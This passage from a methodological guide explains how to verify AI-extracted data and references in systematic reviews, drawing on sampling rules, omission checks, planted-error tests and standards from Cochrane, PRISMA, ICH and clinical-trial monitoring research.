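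For a conference, each flag is an accusation against a named person, so Kim and colleagues recommend that a human review every one. If a large conference received 5,000 papers with 40 references each, and 1% of the references were bad, Claude Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag about 30,000 good references. Reviewing those at three minutes each would take about 1,500 hours.

### What arXiv, conferences and journals do

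arXiv's one-year suspension doesn't end the matter. Afterwards, Tay reports, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept each of the author's papers before arXiv will take it. The rule comes from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section and announced it in a thread on X. arXiv has not put it on a formal page of its site, but Dietterich confirmed it in an interview with *Nature*. Besides hallucinated references, it covers chatbot remarks left in the text and placeholder data. A slightly wrong year is not what arXiv is looking for.

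Conferences have begun to check references themselves. Kim and colleagues report that ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker and rejected papers without review if it confirmed hallucinated references. ICLR also acknowledged a significant number of false alarms from the checker. ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, issued a statement on rejecting papers for the same reason. The detection company GPTZero later found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at NeurIPS 2025, another machine-learning conference.

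Journals have no common rule for published papers that contain hallucinated references. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue in *The Lancet* for retracting any such paper. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the reference. Topaz takes a similar view and thinks a correction is more proportionate than retraction for one or two incidental references. When the audit ended in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

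## Checking extracted data by sample

After checking the references, the author still has to check the table of 2,000 extracted values. The author checks the ten decisive values and the script behind the 120 percentages in full, and has to convert the five unreadable files to text and extract their 100 values again. That leaves 1,770 ordinary values, and about 90 minutes to check a first sample of 180.

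In that time the author can find out which parts of the table are unreliable, if software does the mechanical checks first and the 180 values come from all over the table.

### What software can check first

The prompt should require a word-for-word quotation for every value, along with the page or table it came from. It should also forbid empty cells, because an empty cell could mean either that the paper lacks the information or that the model didn't search for it. Cochrane, which sets standards for reviews of medical evidence, similarly advises human extractors in its handbook to offer "not reported" and "cannot tell" as possible answers, and to record where each piece of information came from.

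A program can then look for each quotation in the file it is attributed to. It should match numbers exactly but words loosely, because line breaks and hyphens in PDFs would otherwise cause false alarms. Each extracted value should also appear in its quotation, unless the model has marked it as calculated.

Software can also reject impossible values. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes using a model to extract measurements of a newer type of solar cell from thousands of papers. A program then converts the units and removes results that physics rules out, such as an efficiency above the theoretical maximum. For a table of medical trials, software could check that no trial analysed more patients than it enrolled and that the numbers in the study arms add up to the total, as they should.

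Suspicious patterns are also worth searching for. ICH, the international body that writes guidelines for drug trials, tells the people who monitor trial data to look for outliers and an "unexpected lack of variability". In an extracted table, such a lack of variability might be the same standard deviation in 12 unrelated trials.

All these tests take seconds, so they can cover the whole table. But a matched quotation shows only that the words are in the file. Suppose a paper's discussion section mentions that "an earlier trial enrolled 240 patients", and the model enters 240 as the enrolment of the paper's own trial. The quotation is genuine and contains the number, but it describes the earlier trial.

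A quotation can also be accurate but out of date if the journal has since corrected the paper. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies*, a list of standards, requires review authors to look for corrections and retractions.

### Choosing the 180 values

Models make more mistakes with some fields and documents than with others, so the author divides the values into groups and judges each group separately.

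| Group | Values | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in running text, such as country and study design | 800 | 60 |
| Numbers in running text, such as doses | 600 | 60 |
| Numbers in tables, including the counts behind the 120 percentages | 370 | 60 |
| Values extracted again from the five unreadable files | 100 | All |

The last group gets a full check because it is small and comes from poor documents. If a second model has extracted the same data, the values on which the two models disagree could form another group to check in full. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found that disagreement between models helped to identify uncertain values.

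To spread the sample across the 95 readable papers, the author shuffles them and takes one random value from each paper in turn. The first 60 papers supply the first group of values, the remaining 35 and then the first 25 again supply the second, and the next 60 in the same order supply the third. Every paper therefore contributes at least one value.

The checker should write down an answer before seeing the model's. Cochrane cites a study in which two people extracting data independently made fewer errors than one person extracting it and a second verifying it. People probably look less hard for a different answer once they have seen one.

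A spreadsheet can show the field and page number but hide the value and quotation, which should keep each check close to 30 seconds. However, if the model used the wrong table, the page number will lead the checker to start there too. When a paper has several similar tables, it is worth hiding the page number as well.

When the checker's answer differs from the model's, the checker won't always be right. Shabih and colleagues asked 13 experts to extract data from solar cell papers, and all 13 agreed in only 13% of cases. Any two of them would have agreed more often, since a single dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity. Still, someone should reopen the paper before counting a difference as an error, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model.

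### When to stop

Before seeing any results, the author should decide when to stop. ICH similarly asks companies that run trials to set acceptable ranges in advance and to look for a systematic cause if the data fall outside them.

For ordinary values, where a missed error wastes 30 minutes, the break-even error rate is one in 60. If you start with no idea of the error rate, you can estimate it as (errors + 1)/(values checked + 2). Comparing this estimate with the break-even rate gives a simple rule for each group.

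| Errors so far | What to do | Estimated error rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop after 60 values | 1/62 = 1.6% |
| 1 | Stop after 120 values | 2/122 = 1.6% |
| 2 | Stop after 180 values | 3/182 = 1.6% |
| 3 | Check the whole group | Above the break-even rate |

If errors are independent, a group with 10% of its values wrong has about a 0.2% chance of passing, one with 5% wrong has about a 5% chance, and one with 1% wrong has an 82% chance. A group with 2% wrong passes about half the time, but this does little harm because near the break-even rate, checking the group is about as good a choice as leaving it alone.

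Suppose the sample gives these results. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals for the error rate.

| Group | Checked | Errors | Estimated error rate for the rest | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in running text | 60 | 0 | 1.6% | 0–6.0% | Stop |
| Numbers in running text | 120 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.02–4.6% | Stop |
| Numbers in tables | 60 | 4 | 8.1% | 1.8–16.2% | Check all 370 |

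The second interval is only approximate, because the author extended that sample after finding an incorrect value. The author should also check the other values extracted from the same paper, but leave them out of the calculation because they weren't chosen at random.

One mistake can make several extracted values wrong. If the model picks the wrong outcome from a paper, the date and result it extracts for that outcome will also be wrong. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the plan for a study that hasn't reported results yet, counts these linked errors as one. That makes sense for estimating how often the model makes mistakes, but every wrong cell still needs correcting.

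The author checks 650 values, including the 100 from the unreadable files, in just under five and a half hours. Checking all 1,870 would take more than 15 hours. About 20 of the 1,220 unchecked values are probably wrong.

The intervals are wide enough that the first group could still have an error rate of 6%, so an author who has to vouch for that group's data to a client needs a larger sample.

### Finding what the model left out

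The sample so far contains only values that the model supplied, so it can't reveal omissions, however large it gets. Similarly, Elicit advertises a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, equal to that of experienced human reviewers, but a hallucination rate doesn't include missing data.

Omissions can outnumber other errors. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 on 58 papers about clinical trials. Missing data made up 87.8% of the errors, and wrong values made up 10.3%. These models are old, and current ones probably miss less.

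Suppose the table in the running example has 24 columns. For the 95 readable papers, the model filled 1,900 cells and marked 380 "not reported". The author can draw a sample from those 380 cells and look for the information in the papers. This takes longer than checking a value, perhaps two minutes per cell, because there is no page to turn to. At that rate, checking is worthwhile only if the model missed information in more than one cell in 15, so a smaller sample will do. If a sample of 30 cells contains no more than one omission, the estimated omission rate is at most 2/32, or 6.25%, and the author can stop.

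If four of the 30 are omissions, the estimate is 5/32, and about 55 of the other 350 cells are probably omissions too. Checking all 350 by hand would take almost 12 hours. Rerunning the extraction on the empty fields, with a prompt that describes each one, would be quicker. Li and colleagues found that prompts tailored to the medical topic raised the share of data found by an average of 14.8 percentage points, though slightly more of the extracted data was wrong. Asking the model to review its own work added only 1.8 points. After the second run, the author has to sample the newly filled cells and those still empty.

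Some omissions leave no empty cell. If a paper describes two trials and the model creates a row for only one, nothing in the table shows that the second is missing.

Clinical trials have the same problem. Hospitals enter patients' data into a trial's database, and monitors traditionally check the entries against the patients' records, a process called *source data verification*. A missing side effect is harder to spot than a missing blood pressure reading, because every patient should have a reading at every visit, but nobody knows in advance which patients will have side effects.

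*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) estimated how often monitors' visits uncovered unrecorded side effects. In the median trial, hospitals entered 7.5% of side effects within a day after monitors had checked the relevant patient visit, and 11.8% within a week. Hospitals would have entered some of these anyway, for instance because a laboratory result had arrived late. For serious side effects, the figures were only 1.7% and 3.6%.

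To find missing rows, the author has to start from the papers. They can draw ten at random and list the trials, study arms and outcomes the review needs from each before opening the table. This takes less than an hour at five minutes per paper. It would expose a general fault, such as a model that always stops after the first trial, but it is a weak test for rarer faults. Even if the table is complete for all ten papers, up to 26% of all the papers could still have something missing.

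The checks now add up to about 15 hours, including almost seven for reading the cited sources. If the author also has to run part of the extraction again, two working days are barely enough.

### How many errors the checker misses

A full check of the 370 numbers from tables won't find every error. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and errors are rare in a good extraction. Sheetz and colleagues describe a cancer trial in which monitors compared all the data with patients' records and still failed to notice that four patients were ineligible.

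*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 articles about this kind of checking. None measured the checkers' accuracy in absolute terms, and those that assessed accuracy only compared one way of checking with another. Hamidi and colleagues find it ironic that trials must keep calibration records for every measuring device but not for the people who inspect the data.

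People also miss a lot when they verify AI output, as the omissions left in Gartlehner and colleagues' test show. The teams that worked without AI missed slightly more, so too much trust in the model can't be the main reason.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure how many errors a checker catches. Before the full check, a colleague changes 20 of the 370 values and keeps a list of the changes. If the checker catches 16 of them, the detection rate is about 80%. If the same check finds 20 real errors, there were probably about 25, so about five remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may help the checker stay alert. After the check, the colleague needs to restore all 20 values, including the ones the checker caught.

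Planted errors are useless in the blind sample, where the checker doesn't see the model's values. They are also less needed there, because the checker has to produce an answer every time and can't just approve the one on the screen.

### What the standards require

PRISMA 2020, a widely used guideline for systematic reviews, lists what authors should report, including how many people collected the data, whether they worked independently and which automation tools they used. It does not require authors to check every extracted value, so those who checked only a sample can follow it by reporting that they did so. Elicit wrongly claims that PRISMA "requires verifying every extracted value". Elicit has a commercial reason to stress verification, because its product links each value to its source passage, which makes verifying faster.

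Cochrane's standards are much stricter than PRISMA. They require at least two people to independently extract all outcome data, the results that go into a review's calculations. Doing the same for study characteristics, such as where a trial took place, is only "highly desirable".

Cochrane's handbook gives good reasons for the strict rule. It cites one study that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews, and another that found substantial errors in at least seven of 27. People did these reviews, so the risk exists even without AI. The handbook also warns that peer reviewers and editors rarely notice such errors.

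In a Cochrane review, checking a sample can't replace the full check of outcome data. The standard calls for two people, so one person checking a model's output doesn't clearly satisfy it. The handbook's passage on automation doesn't resolve this, because it relies on studies that predate large language models and recommends no particular tool.

Newer guidance on AI is less specific. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025), Cochrane and three similar organisations endorse the aims of RAISE, a set of recommendations for using AI in reviews. They allow AI if review authors can show that it won't compromise their review's rigour. A person must oversee the AI's work, and authors should report how they verified the output. Depending on how much is already known about a tool, authors may have to test it within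 their own review first. The statement doesn't specify what share of the values to check.

According to Nested Knowledge, RAISE also recommends that people review a language model's output for hallucinations and missing data, and that they evaluate a tool again in each new domain. Checking only a sample of filled cells would not meet this recommendation, because it would skip the cells the model left empty.

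The lack of a number reflects real uncertainty about how correct an AI-assisted review should be. Flemyng (2025) surveyed 92 people for *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* because this was still "an area of uncertainty". In a later talk on RAISE, Flemyng advised judging a tool's performance by the potential impact of its errors and the amount of human oversight, which is much like the cost rule but without numbers.

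### Three tiers of data

Li and colleagues offer more detailed advice. They sort the data for a meta-analysis into three tiers.

| Tier | Data | How much a person should check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study information, such as authors, location and population | A glance at items that the system has flagged |
| 2 | Judgements of study quality, such as the risk of bias from poor blinding | A review of the model's judgements |
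| 3 | Statistical results, such as effect sizes and confidence intervals | Confirmation of every value |

Their results support the advice for the third tier. Even with tailored prompts, 8% to 19% of the statistical results the models extracted were wrong, and the models missed about a quarter of the results they should have found. One model gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17.

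The advice for the first tier seems to call for too little checking. The models missed 15–28% of the study information, and glancing at flagged items won't show what is missing. Checking a random sample that includes "not reported" cells would be better at finding these omissions and take little time.

The tiers also combine how often models fail with how much a failure matters. Better models will make fewer errors but won't make each error less harmful, so an effect size will still need confirming even if models seldom get it wrong. The harm from an error also depends on the review. Patients' ages belong to the first tier, but in a review of drug doses for children they may determine which trials qualify. It is therefore safer to pick out the decisive values first, whatever their tier, and use the tiers to group the rest.

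### The precedent from clinical trials

The best argument for checking a sample comes from drug trials, where a mistake can harm patients. Monitors used to compare most of a trial's data with patients' records. According to Sheetz and colleagues, visits devoted mainly to this work could use a quarter of the trial's budget.

Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 trials to see what source data verification achieved. Only 3.7% of the data changed after the hospitals first entered it, and in the median trial, verification accounted for changes to 1.1% of the data. The team concluded that the practice has a negligible effect on overall data quality. All ten authors worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, or for Medidata, which sells software and services for trials.

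Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more direct test in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*. They ran a trial of COVID-19 treatments without source data verification until a funder demanded it, after all the treatment groups had closed. Staff then checked the data of 333 patients and changed 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%. The changes moved nine patients' recovery dates and added two side effects, but didn't alter any of the trial's conclusions. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 50 hours and $4,900 for each changed field.

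ICH's current guideline, E6(R3), lets monitors check a sample of trial data against the records. They should adjust the sample size if earlier results suggest poor quality, but they must still verify the data that the monitoring plan identifies as more critical. The procedure for the extracted table follows the same pattern, with a full check of the decisive values and a sample check of the rest.

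The evidence from trials doesn't justify checking as little of an AI-extracted table, though. The COVID-19 trial had few errors partly because its organisers used a short daily checklist for each patient and, at some hospitals, had laboratory results transferred automatically. The tests of AI extraction found far higher error rates.

If each value in a table takes half a minute to check and 1% of values are wrong, finding each error takes about 50 minutes, compared with 50 hours in the COVID-19 trial. A full check can therefore be sensible for a table even when it would be wasteful in a trial.

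Hamidi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the number of corrections doesn't include the errors checkers missed. If checkers overlook many errors, a low correction rate is weak evidence that the data are good. They argue that it is unsafe to cut back on checking without knowing how many critical errors would go unnoticed. Planting errors in a table is an easy way to estimate this roughly.

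### When to sample again

An error rate measured on a sample may no longer apply if the model, the prompt or the kind of document changes. In the test by Lagisz and colleagues, for example, an update to Elicit may have made it less accurate.

Results may also change even if nobody deliberately changes anything. The planned study of semi-automated extraction will test this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 25 trials at the start, a week later and a month later. Until there are results, it is sensible to rerun a few papers whenever an extraction lasts more than a few weeks, and to have a program list the values that differ.

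When the model version or the prompt changes, the author can use the 650 values that a person has already checked as an answer key. The author runs the new version on the same papers and has a program compare its answers with the key, which takes almost no human time. The key should also include the "not reported" cells that the author checked, because a new version may miss fewer values but invent more. If the author used these papers to improve the prompt, the new version will score better on them than on others, so a fresh sample of 60 values from other papers is safer.

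The answer key is of little use for a new type of document. If the next batch contains scanned reports from the 1980s, papers in another language, or papers from a field that lays out its tables differently, the author should treat it as a new group and start again with 60 values and 30 "not reported" cells, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.
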